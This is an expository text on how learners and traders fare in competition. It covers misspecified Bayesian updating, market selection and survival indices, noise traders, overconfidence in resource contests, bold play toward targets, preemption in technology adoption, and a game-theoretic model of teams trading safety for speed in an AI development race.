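In the simulation of a misspecified prior, the coin again had a 0.7 chance of heads. The Bayesian considered probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, while the UCB learner considered 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3. Over a million rounds, the UCB learner ended up with nearly all the wealth. During the first 10,000 rounds, however, the Bayesian held at least half of it about half the time.

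This makes the Bayesian's wrong list look safer than it was. The Bayesian loses 0.028 log units a round once it settles on 0.8, so it must have lost about 140 by round 5,000. If the two learners were still level then, the UCB learner had lost about as much, even though its list included the right answer. UCB learns slowly because it records results only for the hypothesis it bet on, although every outcome in this market shows how all the hypotheses would have done. A learner with a regret of ½ ln T would have overtaken the same Bayesian after about 80 rounds.

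### Learning more slowly on purpose

The Bayesian's trouble in these cases is that it becomes certain of one hypothesis when a mixture would be more accurate. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2025), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, analyze a more cautious rule. After each observation, the agent calculates what a Bayesian would believe, but moves only part of the way there:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian update.

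The fraction γ shrinks as observations accumulate, for example to 1/*n* after *n* observations. Bervoets and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions then converge to those of the best possible mixture of its hypotheses.

Suppose the true chance of heads is two thirds and the agent considers only three quarters and one quarter. A Bayesian becomes certain of three quarters and loses about 0.017 a round. The cautious agent settles on a probability of five sixths for the first hypothesis and one sixth for the second, so it gives heads its true chance of two thirds.

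The cautious agent does better because it averages its updated beliefs over many observations, and the average settles where the evidence for the two hypotheses balances. Slower learning alone would not achieve this, because an agent that counted each observation as weaker evidence than it is would still become certain of three quarters, only later. The cautious agent can also infer that the truth is probably not on its list if it has plenty of data and its probability still does not concentrate on one hypothesis.

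This kind of caution has drawbacks. In an example from Bervoets and colleagues, an agent has to work out which of two states it is in, and believes its signals are right 90% of the time when they are right only two thirds of the time. A Bayesian still becomes certain of the right state, because most signals point to it. The cautious agent never gives that state a probability above 17/24, or about 71%. The cautious rule can also be very slow when the agent's list of hypotheses includes the true one. With γ equal to 1/n, the probability left on a wrong hypothesis falls only about as fast as 1/ln n, while a Bayesian's falls exponentially. In the market of Easley and colleagues, a Bayesian with the same list would drive the cautious agent out.

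### Errors in updating

A Bayesian agent whose hypotheses include the true one can also fail because it updates imprecisely. Easley and colleagues consider an agent that compares two hypotheses by their log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In each period, the agent gives slightly too much weight to the new observation and slightly too little to its existing log odds, or the reverse. The two errors are equally likely, so they average zero.

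The errors still accumulate, because a decrease and an increase of the same percentage do not cancel out. If the agent multiplies its old evidence by 0.9 in one period and by 1.1 in another, 0.99 of that evidence remains. Old evidence therefore fades, and the agent's beliefs keep moving with recent events. Easley and colleagues prove that these beliefs never converge and that the agent's regret grows in proportion to time, so any learner that converges on the truth eventually drives the agent out.

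How soon this matters depends heavily on the size of the errors. A piece of evidence typically loses half its weight after about 140 periods with errors of 10%, and after about 14,000 periods with errors of 1%. If each observation adds 0.02 to the log odds, as in the product trials earlier, an agent with 1% errors typically retains log odds in the hundreds. Its remaining doubt is too small to affect its bets, and a rival could wait longer than any real market lasts to profit from that doubt.

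The kind of error also matters. In the cautious rule of Bervoets and colleagues, errors that average zero do no harm, because they affect only the latest update, and the agent gives each new update less weight. But the errors that Easley and colleagues study rescale everything the agent has learned. An agent that updates imprecisely could avoid most of this damage by keeping a record of its observations and recalculating its beliefs from it.

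### A floor under every hypothesis

Easley and colleagues propose two ways to make a Bayesian more robust without giving up its speed, one of which deals with changes in the world.

Suppose a coin lands heads three quarters of the time for 600 rounds and one quarter of the time for the next 300. A Bayesian whose only hypotheses are these two fixed biases has log odds of about 330 in favour of the first by round 600. Each round after the change reduces them by about 0.55, so it would need another 600 rounds to change its mind, and more if the first phase had been longer. It keeps betting on heads to the end and loses about 165 log units.

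The remedy is to stop the probability of any hypothesis from getting too close to zero. After the ordinary Bayesian update in round *t*, the agent adds 1/t² to the probability of each hypothesis and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. At round 600, the neglected hypothesis has a probability of at least about one in 360,000. After the change, the agent recovers in about 23 rounds and loses about 13 log units instead of 165.

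The additions shrink quickly enough that their total is finite. With two hypotheses, the agent loses at most about 2.3 log units to the floor over an unlimited number of rounds if the world never changes. Easley and colleagues measure regret against an agent that knew every phase in advance. They prove that, with high probability, regret stays bounded in a stable world and grows only in proportion to *n* ln T in a world with *n* stable phases. No-regret methods for changing worlds can match the second guarantee, but their regret keeps growing even when nothing changes.

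The floor on each hypothesis's probability helps only if the world changes to match one of the agent's hypotheses. An agent with a misspecified prior keeps giving weight to several wrong hypotheses and may still lose a fixed amount per period.

### A fallback learner

The other proposal addresses the case where the agent's list of hypotheses omits the true one. The agent bets as a Bayesian but also runs a no-regret learner as a fallback, without staking anything on it. It tracks how far its log wealth has fallen behind what the fallback would have earned, and switches to the fallback permanently if the gap reaches a threshold.

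The difficulty is to set a threshold that bad luck alone will rarely trigger. Easley and colleagues use

L √(2t ln(π²t²/(6δλ))),

where *L* is the most that the two strategies' log growth can differ by in one round, δ is the acceptable chance of a false switch, and λ is the smallest prior probability on the Bayesian's list. They set δ to 1/T. If the truth is on the list, the agent then switches by mistake with a probability of at most 1/T, and its expected regret stays bounded. Otherwise its regret is at most the fallback's regret plus roughly the threshold, which grows a little faster than √T. The average regret per round therefore still falls to zero.

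The threshold is too high to protect an agent in competition. The misspecified Bayesian from the simulation loses 0.028 log units a round. If it played for a million rounds with a good fallback, it would switch after about 560,000 rounds, when it was nearly 16,000 log units behind. It would then learn as well as its rivals, but with practically nothing left to bet.

A much lower threshold gives the same protection against false switches. If the Bayesian's prior is right, the ratio of the fallback's wealth to the Bayesian's is as unlikely to grow large as the wealth of the imaginary bettor in the Statistical Gödel Machine. After allowing for the prior probability of the true hypothesis, the agent can use a constant threshold of ln(1/(δλ)), about 15 in this example, and would then switch after roughly 600 rounds.

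An agent that can divide its resources can give part of its wealth to the Bayesian strategy and part to the fallback and let both grow, as in the hedge of Lillo and colleagues, so it does not need to switch between them. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the total log loss of a market of Kelly bettors exceeds that of any participant by at most ln(1/w), where *w* is the participant's starting share of the wealth. This bound applies to the divided agent if we treat its two strategies as participants in such a market.

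The agent can set the shares according to how much it trusts its list. If it gives the fallback 1% of its wealth, it loses 0.01 log units when the list contains the truth, and ends at most 4.6 behind the fallback when it doesn't. The misspecified Bayesian in the simulation falls behind by 0.028 a round, so such an agent would recover the 4.6 against it within a few hundred rounds. Switching is still useful for an agent that must commit everything to one plan at a time, such as a firm with a single factory.

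An agent can also list hypotheses that describe only part of the world. A forecaster might know that it rarely snows in July without having any view about rain. *Learning incomplete models using dominant markets*, a post on the forum LessWrong, constructs a forecast from a market of imaginary traders and proves that the forecast converges to every true partial model on the list. The agent can then benefit from what it knows without having a complete and correct hypothesis.

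### What the market model assumes

The results depend on wealth compounding. If agents instead received a separate payoff each period, as sellers on a retail platform roughly do, a slow learner could keep earning indefinitely. Easley and colleagues expect similar results wherever profits determine later budgets.

Other assumptions make accuracy unusually decisive. There is an asset for every state, all agents save at the same rate, and none is large enough to consider its own effect on prices. If some states have no asset or agents save at different rates, a more accurate agent may not win. Agents must also put some wealth on every state to avoid ruin.

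The agents in the model also learn only from the states and ignore what they could infer from prices about their rivals' beliefs. An agent that uses prices can protect itself by dividing its wealth in proportion to them, because it then gets back exactly what it put in, whichever state occurs. Its share never falls, so it survives alongside a perfect Bayesian without knowing anything about the probabilities. However, it depends on others to set the prices, and its share can never grow.

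A fractional Kelly bettor, which in effect averages its own belief with the market's, falls behind more slowly than a full Kelly bettor with the same mistaken belief. Suppose the market correctly prices a fair coin at 0.5, but an agent believes the chance of heads is 0.55. At half Kelly, the agent loses about 0.00125 in log wealth per round on average, a quarter of its loss at full Kelly. Its share of wealth still shrinks toward zero, but takes about four times as long. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest choosing the fraction by comparing the agent's evidence with the market's. An agent that has seen 50 trials and thinks the market reflects another 150 would give its own belief a weight of one quarter.

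*The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* shows that if agents learn from prices, even naively, prices can be more accurate than the most accurate agent. Blume and Easley found that this does not happen in the long run in the basic model with fixed beliefs. In that model, wealth moves to whichever agent is closest to the truth, and prices come to reflect that agent's beliefs, including its mistakes.

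## When competition does not reward accuracy

An agent with worse beliefs than its rivals can still end up with nearly all the resources if it saves more than they do, or if they cannot bet against its mistakes. When agents claim resources directly instead of trading for them, an agent can also benefit from overrating itself.

### Patience against accuracy

The market selection hypothesis is the idea that markets move wealth towards agents who judge accurately and eventually drive out the rest. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, trace it to a dispute about firms. Critics had objected to economic theory's assumption that firms maximize profits, because managers lack the information to do so. Milton Friedman replied in 1953 that a firm that happens to act as if it were maximizing profits will prosper and expand, while other firms lose resources. In 1964 Paul Cootner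 argued similarly that investors who forecast prices well get richer, so their forecasts increasingly influence the price.

Economists accepted this reasoning for decades before anyone worked out when it holds. Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley more generally in 2006, proved a version for complete markets, in which traders can bet separately on every possible outcome. If total resources also stay within fixed limits, a trader's survival depends only on its patience and its beliefs. Each trader has a survival index,

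ln β − D,

where β is its discount factor, the weight it gives to consumption next period compared with consumption now, and D is the relative entropy of its beliefs. A trader vanishes if any other trader has a higher index.

A trader with logarithmic utility, which values every doubling of its consumption equally, saves exactly the fraction β of its wealth each period. For such a trader, ln β is the growth lost to spending and D is the growth lost to error, so we can compare the two directly. Suppose one trader knows that a coin is fair and saves 98% of its wealth, while another thinks the coin lands heads 57% of the time and saves 99%:

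| Trader | ln β | D | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, saves 98% | −0.02020 | 0 | −0.02020 |
| Mistaken, saves 99% | −0.01005 | 0.00990 | −0.01995 |

The mistaken trader has the higher index, so the informed one vanishes. The price of an asset that pays 1 on heads then settles at 57% of the price of a sure payment of 1, although the coin is fair. But the mistaken trader's advantage is so small that it takes about 300,000 periods to outweigh a typical run of bad luck, and until then who is ahead is largely a matter of luck.

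A small difference in saving can make up for a fairly large error because the loss from an error grows with its square. A trader who saves 99% can be wrong by up to 7.1 percentage points without falling behind the informed trader who saves 98%, and one who saves 98.1% can be wrong by up to 2.3 points.

The same arithmetic applies to money spent on research. An agent that spends 1% of its wealth every period to learn the true odds loses to an otherwise identical rival that does no research, as long as the rival's estimate is off by less than about seven percentage points. Research is much better value if the agent can pay for it once and use the answer from then on.

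The informed trader has done nothing wrong by its own standards, because it spent its wealth when it wanted to. But an agent that wants resources in order to compete has to consider the combined effect of spending and error on its wealth.

### Where taste for risk matters

Taste for risk has no place in the index, even though betting too much or too little reduces growth. Blume and Easley had found that it did matter in an earlier model, from 1992. Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, explain that the traders in that model all saved at the same rate. Under that condition, accurate traders with logarithmic utility, who bet the Kelly stake, drove out everyone else, including accurate traders with other tastes for risk.

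In the 2006 model, traders also choose how much to save. They trade until the ratio of their marginal utilities (the value each puts on a little more consumption) reflects their patience and beliefs. If one trader has a lower index than another, the ratio of its marginal utility to the other's grows without limit. Because total resources are limited, this can happen only if the lower-index trader's consumption falls to zero, whatever its taste for risk.

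A trader's taste for risk affects how quickly it vanishes. In an example from *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs* (Massari, 2017), a coin is fair, but one trader thinks the chance of heads is 0.6 and another thinks it is 0.7. The first has logarithmic utility and the second is five times as risk-averse. If they are alone in the market, the first takes over because it is more accurate. If a perfectly informed trader joins them, both vanish, but the less accurate one vanishes more slowly because it bets much less on its mistaken belief. Its consumption shrinks by about 1.7% a period, and the other's by about 2.0%.

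Who survives can also depend on tastes if total resources keep growing. Blume and Easley show that traders who are more willing to let their consumption rise over time then have an advantage. In an economy growing at 2% a period, a trader half as risk-averse as one with logarithmic utility gains about 0.01 on its index, enough to make up for misjudging a fair coin's chance of heads by seven percentage points. They point out that the same advantage would exist without uncertainty, so it comes from a willingness to postpone consumption and has little to do with risk.

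### When nobody can take the other side

To gain from a rival's mistake, an agent needs a way to bet against it. In an incomplete market, some of the necessary bets do not exist. Blume and Easley construct an example in which an optimist drives out a trader who knows the truth:

1. Two traders start with equal wealth. They can save only by buying a single asset, which a third trader sells.
2. The asset returns 2 for every 1 invested. One trader knows this, but the other is certain that it will return 3 and never learns otherwise.
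3. Both traders are equally patient and have the same tastes, which lead them to save one eighth of their wealth for each unit of return they expect. The accurate trader therefore saves 1/4 of its wealth and the optimist saves 3/8.
4. Both receive the true return of 2. The accurate trader's wealth is multiplied by 2 × 1/4, or 0.5, and the optimist's by 2 × 3/8, or 0.75.

The ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate trader's grows by a factor of 1.5 every period. After ten periods, the accurate trader's share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to less than 2%.

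The optimist's investments always return less than it expects, but it wins because it spends its wealth more slowly. The accurate trader cannot exploit the mistake, because the only asset pays both of them the same. If another asset paid only when the return was 3, the accurate trader could sell it to the optimist and never have to pay out.

Optimism helps here only because these traders' preferences lead them to save more when they expect a higher return. Some people save less in that case, since they can reach the same future income with less savings. Among traders like that, a pessimist would save the most and win.

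Blume and Easley concede their example is contrived, but Coury and Sciubba show the problem is general. When there are fewer assets than possible outcomes, traders with different beliefs can behave identically. Suppose an asset will pay 1, 2 or 3. A trader who thinks the three payoffs equally likely expects 2 on average, and so does one who gives the middle payoff an 80% chance and the others 10% each. If both have a secure income, the interest rate is zero, and the asset costs 2, neither wants to buy or sell it. At least one of them is wrong, but nobody can profit from the error without an asset that pays differently in the middle case.

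Other errors survive even though they affect prices. Coury and Sciubba start with two identical traders who have no reason to trade, then make one of them slightly less patient. This gives her a reason to borrow, but if she is also too pessimistic about her future income, she has a reason to save, and the two effects can cancel out. She then keeps living off her own income and survives alongside a trader who is more patient and better informed. If she learned the truth, she would start to borrow, prices would change, and she might no longer survive.

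Accurate beliefs do not guarantee survival in an incomplete market either. Coury and Sciubba describe a result by Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay about two traders who can use only one asset to insure their incomes. Under certain conditions, one trader may not survive even if both know the truth and are equally patient.

### The case for noise traders

In financial economics, "noise traders" are people who trade on information unrelated to an asset's value. J. Bradford De Long and three colleagues argued in two papers, from 1990 and 1991, that such traders can do well and may even take over a market. The 1990 paper showed that they can earn higher average returns than rational traders because they take more risk. But it assumed a fixed number of noise traders, so it could not show that they would survive competition.

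The second paper argued that overconfident traders' wealth could grow faster than that of rational traders. This is possible if the rational traders are too cautious to maximize growth. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and pays even money, so the Kelly stake is 20%. A trader who knows the odds but is twice as risk-averse as one with logarithmic utility stakes only about 10%, and its wealth grows at 1.5% a round. An equally risk-averse trader who believes the chance of heads is 70% stakes about 21%, and its wealth grows at 2.0%. The second trader's overconfidence almost exactly offsets its caution, and after 1,000 rounds it typically has about 140 times as much wealth as the first.

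Blume and Easley reply that the 1991 model fixes prices from outside, so the traders never trade with each other. Suppose instead that the two kinds of trader in the coin example set the odds by trading with each other. Once the overconfident traders hold most of the wealth, they push the price of the heads asset up to nearly 0.70. The tails asset then costs little more than 0.30 but pays 1 with probability 0.40, so the informed trader can profit by buying it.

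De Long and his colleagues also argued that noise traders could survive as a group even if almost all of them failed, because a few lucky ones would grow fast enough to make up for the rest. Suppose each noise trader bets 60% of its wealth at even money on its own coin, again with a 0.6 chance of heads. Its expected wealth rises by 12% a round, compared with 4% for an informed trader who stakes 20%. But the noise trader's growth rate is −8.5%, so its wealth almost certainly shrinks in the long run.

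For average wealth to keep growing at 12%, some traders have to win about 86% of their bets. An infinite group always has enough traders this lucky, but a finite group eventually doesn't, and after 90 rounds even a group of a million probably has none. Blume and Easley prove that the noise traders' combined share of wealth falls to zero in any finite group. De Long and his colleagues reached the opposite conclusion because they took the number of traders to infinity before taking time to infinity.

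This counters the claim that a fixed set of noise traders can survive forever. Noise traders could still have a lasting influence on prices, because new ones may keep arriving to replace those who fail, as they do in the 1990 paper.

### Leaning on the consensus

In *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, Pietro Dindo and Filippo Massari work out how equally patient agents can make a complete market more accurate than any of them by partly deferring to it. Each agent's belief is

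(1 − α) × market probability + α × own view,

where α is the weight it gives its own view. With logarithmic utility, this produces the same bets as fractional Kelly.

In their main example, a coin is fair, but one agent's own view of the chance of heads is 0.4 and the other's is 0.7. If neither defers to the market, the first agent takes over and the market probability settles at 0.4. Now suppose each gives its own view a weight of only 0.2:

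- When the first agent holds nearly all the wealth, the market probability is close to 0.4. The second agent then believes 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.46. This is closer to the truth, so the second agent gains wealth.
- When the second agent holds nearly all the wealth, the market probability is close to 0.7. The first agent then believes 0.64, which is closer to the truth than 0.7, so the first agent gains wealth.

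Neither agent can take over. The market probability tends to return to about 0.49, the level at which the two are equally accurate, so it is usually much closer to the truth than either agent's own view. If both give their own views less weight, the market gets even closer to 0.5, although this may take much longer.

Deferring to the market can save the second agent, which would otherwise vanish, but only if it defers enough. If it gives its own view a weight of 0.9, its probability is 0.67 when the market's is 0.4, and the first agent still drives it out. Dindo and Massari also prove that mixing in the market probability this way never makes an agent less accurate in the long run than relying on its own view alone.

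The market is more accurate than its best member only if the agents err in opposite directions. If both thought heads too likely, no average of their views would be more accurate than the less biased view. The more accurate agent also has to defer. If it relies entirely on its own view while the other defers, both survive, but the market is no more accurate in the long run than the more accurate agent alone.

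Deferring to the most successful trader can also ruin an agent. Massari analyzes a strategy of copying whichever trader has done best so far. It works if one trader stays ahead, but leads to ruin if the lead keeps changing between traders with clearly different beliefs. Suppose a coin alternates between heads and tails, one trader always gives heads a probability of 2/3, and another always gives it 1/3. After each head, the copier adopts the beliefs of the trader who favours heads, just before a tail comes up. Every two rounds, the copier loses a quarter of its wealth relative to each of the other traders.

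An agent that takes its probabilities from market prices avoids these losses, but its survival still depends on how much it saves relative to other traders. It considers every asset fairly priced, while traders who disagree with the prices expect to profit. If those traders are more risk-averse than logarithmic utility implies, the expected profits lead them to save less, and the agent that follows the market eventually owns nearly everything. If they are less risk-averse, they save more and drive it out of the market. Massari proves this for traders who all have the same patience and risk aversion, as long as the lead among the others keeps changing.

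### Claiming a disputed resource

Animals, firms and states often compete by claiming a resource and, if necessary, fighting for it. Dominic Johnson and James Fowler (2011), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, modeled this kind of contest to explain why people so often overrate themselves. Two agents want a resource worth *r*, and each decides whether to claim it:

- If only one agent claims the resource, it gets it without a fight.
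- If neither claims it, neither gets it.
- If both claim it, they fight. Each pays a cost *c*, and the stronger one wins the resource.

In Johnson and Fowler's model, an agent claims a resource if it thinks it is stronger than its rival, but it misjudges the rival's strength. An overconfident agent also overestimates its own strength by a fixed amount. Johnson and Fowler found that overconfidence spreads when the resource is valuable enough relative to the harm done by fighting.

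To see where the threshold lies, suppose that agents overestimate or underestimate a rival by the same amount ε, with equal probability. Suppose also that ε is small compared with the usual differences in strength. Most agents are unbiased, but one is slightly overconfident. It makes extra claims in two situations, which are about equally common:

- It is stronger by just under ε, but has overestimated its rival. An unbiased agent would back down here. Half the time the rival backs down too, and otherwise they fight and the overconfident agent wins. It gains r − c/2 on average.
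- It is weaker by just over ε, but has underestimated its rival. The rival always claims the resource as well, so the overconfident agent loses the fight and *c*.

Overconfidence is therefore advantageous if *r* − *c*/2 is greater than *c*, so the resource must be worth more than 1.5 times the cost of a fight. If the resource is worth 2 and a fight costs 1, the agent gains 1.5 in the first situation and loses 1 in the second.

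Above this threshold, overconfidence increases until it equals ε. At that point, an agent never backs down from a rival it could beat, and more overconfidence would only lead it into fights it is bound to lose. The less accurately agents can judge their rivals, the more overconfident they become. If the resource is worth between a third and 1.5 times the cost of a fight, unbiased agents do best. If it is worth less than a third of that cost, underconfident agents do best.

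Overconfidence may spread even when it is bad for everyone. When all agents are overconfident by ε, no resource goes unclaimed, but there are four times as many fights as among unbiased agents. Overconfident agents do better on average than unbiased ones only if the resource is worth more than six times the damage a fight does to each agent. If it is worth between 1.5 and 6 times that damage, each agent gains by being overconfident whatever the others do, but all would do better if everyone were unbiased.

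James Marshall and colleagues criticize explanations of this kind in *On Evolutionary Explanations of Cognitive Biases* (2013) for not separating biased beliefs from biased behaviour. Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson raised a similar problem in *The Subtleties of Error Management* (2010). An agent may act as if it overrated itself simply because it has weighed the costs and benefits correctly.

The agents in the contest model cannot do this. They claim whenever they think they are stronger, without considering what the resource is worth or what a fight would cost, so only a bias can make them bolder. Consider instead an agent with accurate beliefs that does weigh these things. Its rival looks slightly stronger, but the agent knows that its judgement is off by ε in one direction or the other, so it has an even chance of being the stronger one. If it claims the resource, it can expect

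½(r − c/2) − ½c,

which is positive when *r* is more than 1.5 times *c*. This is the same threshold as before, and above it the agent claims the resource in exactly the same cases as the overconfident one. It is bolder than an agent that trusts its first impression, because it allows for the chance that the impression is wrong.

The two agents behave differently when conditions change. If fighting becomes twice as harmful, the agent with accurate beliefs can back down at once, while the overconfident one keeps fighting. The overconfident agent may also rely on its inflated opinion of itself in other decisions. If it could bet on its own fights, it would stake too much.

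## Races, deadlines and prizes for the first

When a competition goes on indefinitely, the growth rate largely decides who ends up with the resources. But many competitions end at a deadline or when someone wins. A firm may have to repay a loan by a certain date, or the first company to patent a drug may take the whole market. An agent in such a position has to reach a target in time, and the stake that gives it the best chance can be far above or far below the Kelly stake.

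### Reaching a target

Suppose an agent has 50 and needs 100, or its creditors will close it down. It can bet any amount it has at even money, as often as it likes, but it wins each bet with a probability of only 0.4. The Kelly stake is zero, yet an agent that never bets is sure to fail. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that when the odds are fair or unfavourable, no strategy gives a higher chance of success than *bold play*, which means always staking everything the agent has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less (Chen 2012).

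These are the chances of reaching 100 before going broke:

| Stake | Wins 40% of bets | Wins 60% of bets |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 at once | 40% | 60% |
| 10 at a time | 12% | 88% |
| 1 at a time | 1 in 640 million | almost certain |

At the bad odds, each bet loses a fifth of the stake on average, so the agent should stake as little as possible in total. With bold play, it stakes 50 once and loses 10 on average. If it bets 10 at a time, it stakes an average of about 190 in total before it finishes, and loses about 38.

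At favourable odds the advice is reversed, and the agent should always bet the smallest amount allowed. *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* describes Ross's proof of this. *Continuous-Time Red and Black* gives a rule for both cases, which is to maximize the average gain divided by the variance. The average gain is proportional to the stake and the variance to its square, so small stakes are best when the average gain is positive and large ones when it is negative.

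An agent that does not know its odds can benefit from testing them first. If its chance of winning each bet is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, each strategy in the table succeeds half the time. If the agent instead bets 1 at a time until it is 8 ahead or 8 behind, then keeps betting 1 if ahead and switches to bold play if behind, its chance of reaching the target rises to about 63%. The test takes about 37 bets on average and is wrong less than 4% of the time.

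A deadline can rule this out, and it can make large stakes necessary even at good odds. Suppose the agent wins 60% of its bets but has time for only three. The Kelly stake is 20%, so even three wins would leave a Kelly bettor with only 86, short of the target of 100. The best plan is to stake 25 first and then choose the later stakes so that winning any two of the three bets is enough to reach 100. This succeeds 65% of the time. With 101 bets, the best plan succeeds 98% of the time, and most of its stakes can be much smaller.

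Bold play also requires the agent to be able to make large bets. Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth (1972) showed in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* that bold play may no longer be best when the casino limits the stakes.

### Beating one rival

The Kelly stake seems poorly suited to an agent that only needs to finish ahead of one rival. Suppose a Kelly bettor stakes 20% of its wealth on heads with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A rival that stakes 21% finishes slightly ahead whenever the coin lands heads, so it wins 60% of one-round contests.

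Bell and Cover (1988), in *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios*, found a way to prevent this. Before investing, the Kelly bettor stakes all its resources on a fair gamble that is equally likely to return any amount between zero and twice what it had. It then invests the result using the Kelly strategy. No rival with the same starting resources can have more than a 50% chance of finishing ahead, whatever it does.

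The proof uses the ratio *R* of the rival's final resources to what Kelly betting would have produced without the gamble. Bell and Cover show that the average of *R* is at most 1 for every strategy. The rival that stakes 21%, for example, has a ratio of 1.0083 after heads and 0.9875 after tails, which average exactly 1 when weighted by their probabilities. If the gamble multiplies the Kelly bettor's resources by *W*, the rival finishes ahead when *W* is less than *R*. Since *W* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the probability of this for a given *R* is at most *R*/2. The average of *R* is at most 1, so the rival's overall chance of finishing ahead is at most one half.

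The result holds for any number of rounds, including one. It also covers other ways of rewarding relative success, as long as a higher ratio is never worse. Only the opening gamble depends on the payoff, and some payoffs don't require one. So an agent that wants to beat a rival can invest the same way as one that wants growth.

This result assumes that there are only two agents, and that they start with equal resources, know the true odds, and can take fair gambles. The opening gamble also lowers log resources by 0.31 on average, which matters for an agent that will keep competing afterwards. The Kelly bettor needs about 15 rounds with this coin to grow by that much.

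An agent that starts behind has to take more risk. Suppose its rival has twice its resources and both can make only fair gambles. In Bell and Cover's solution, the poorer agent accepts a 50% chance of losing everything for a 50% chance of an even contest, so it finishes ahead 25% of the time. If it took no risk, the richer agent could guarantee a win by taking none either.

### Moving first

Fear that a rival will act first can eliminate the gain from waiting before an irreversible step. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) analyzed this in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* for two firms that can each adopt a new technology. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, describes their model, in which the cost of adopting falls over time and a firm earns more while it is the only adopter.

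Suppose the technology costs 100 now, its price falls by 10% a year, and the firms discount future money at 10% a year. A firm earns 10 a year if it alone has the technology, 4 a year if both have it, and nothing without it. In today's money:

- A firm with no rival waits about seven years, until the cost is 50. The opportunity is worth 25.
- A firm that is certain to go first also waits seven years. Its rival follows after 16 years, when the cost is 20, so going first is worth 13.
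- If either firm can go first, each wants to move just before the other. This brings the date forward until going first is worth no more than going second, which happens after about 2.2 years at a cost of 80. Both firms then get 4.

Having to share the market later lowers the value from 25 to 13, and the fear of being second lowers it by another 9. Neither firm can avoid this by waiting, because the other would adopt first. But Fudenberg and Tirole also found that both firms can wait and adopt together at a late date if the gain from going first is small enough, for example because the old technology is almost as profitable.

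The same pressure shortens the search for evidence. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) models two companies that test whether a technology is feasible without seeing each other's results, where the first to act gets the higher payoff. The effect can be large for the firm that had to choose between two product designs. With one trial a day and no rival, it should test until its chance of error is about 0.7%, which takes about 240 days. If each day also brings a 1% chance that a rival will launch first, which would lower the firm's log resources by 0.5, the expected loss from each day of testing is about twenty times as large. The firm should then stop after about 50 days and accept a 17% chance of choosing the wrong design.

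But a rival does not always make an agent hurry. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found that even a tiny head start can make the other firms give up if they can't leapfrog the leader. The leader can then take its time.

### Racing to the precipice

In these examples a hasty agent harms mainly itself. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied a race in which the winner's haste can ruin everyone. Their example is a race to build the first powerful AI, but the model applies to any dangerous technology with a large prize for the first. It works like this:

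1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins the race.
4. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster.
5. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

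The teams' enmity is *e*. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The weight of capability is μ. A team can gain at most one point by abandoning safety, which makes little difference when μ is large.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own safety level. That equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

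**If no team knows any capability, even its own,** all choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *x* raises its chance of winning by *x*/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. It also adds *x* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at

s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if this is more than 1.

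**If each team knows only its own capability,** it chooses

s = c/(en − e + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take the most risk.

**If every team knows every team's capability,** only the gap Δ between the best team and the second best matters. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level that is Δ lower than the leader's level, *s*. Overtaking is worth *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can therefore prevent a challenge by choosing *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if the gap is larger than *e*.

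Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Weight of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams | Know nothing | Know their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

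The risk falls as capability matters more and as the teams become less hostile. Adding teams usually increases the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, as in the last two rows. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Ignorance is always safest in this model. A team with private knowledge of its own capability has a reason to cut corners if it is weak, and public knowledge of every team's capability gives the leader a reason to do so if its rival is close behind. Which kind of knowledge is worse depends on how likely these situations are. When capability matters a lot, it is rare for every team to be weak but fairly common for the best two to be close, so public knowledge is more dangerous.

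A single team cannot fix the problem by being careful. With two ignorant teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and each has an expected payoff of 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each would get 0.5. But if one chose complete safety while the other stayed at 0.5, the safer team would win one race in eight, and its expected payoff would fall to 0.125.

### When knowledge or a lead makes racers careful

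Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck. In their model of two states, a state with a lead of *k* over its rival wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−mk)),

where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of half a point, a state wins 62% of the time if *m* is 1 and 99% of the time if *m* is 10.

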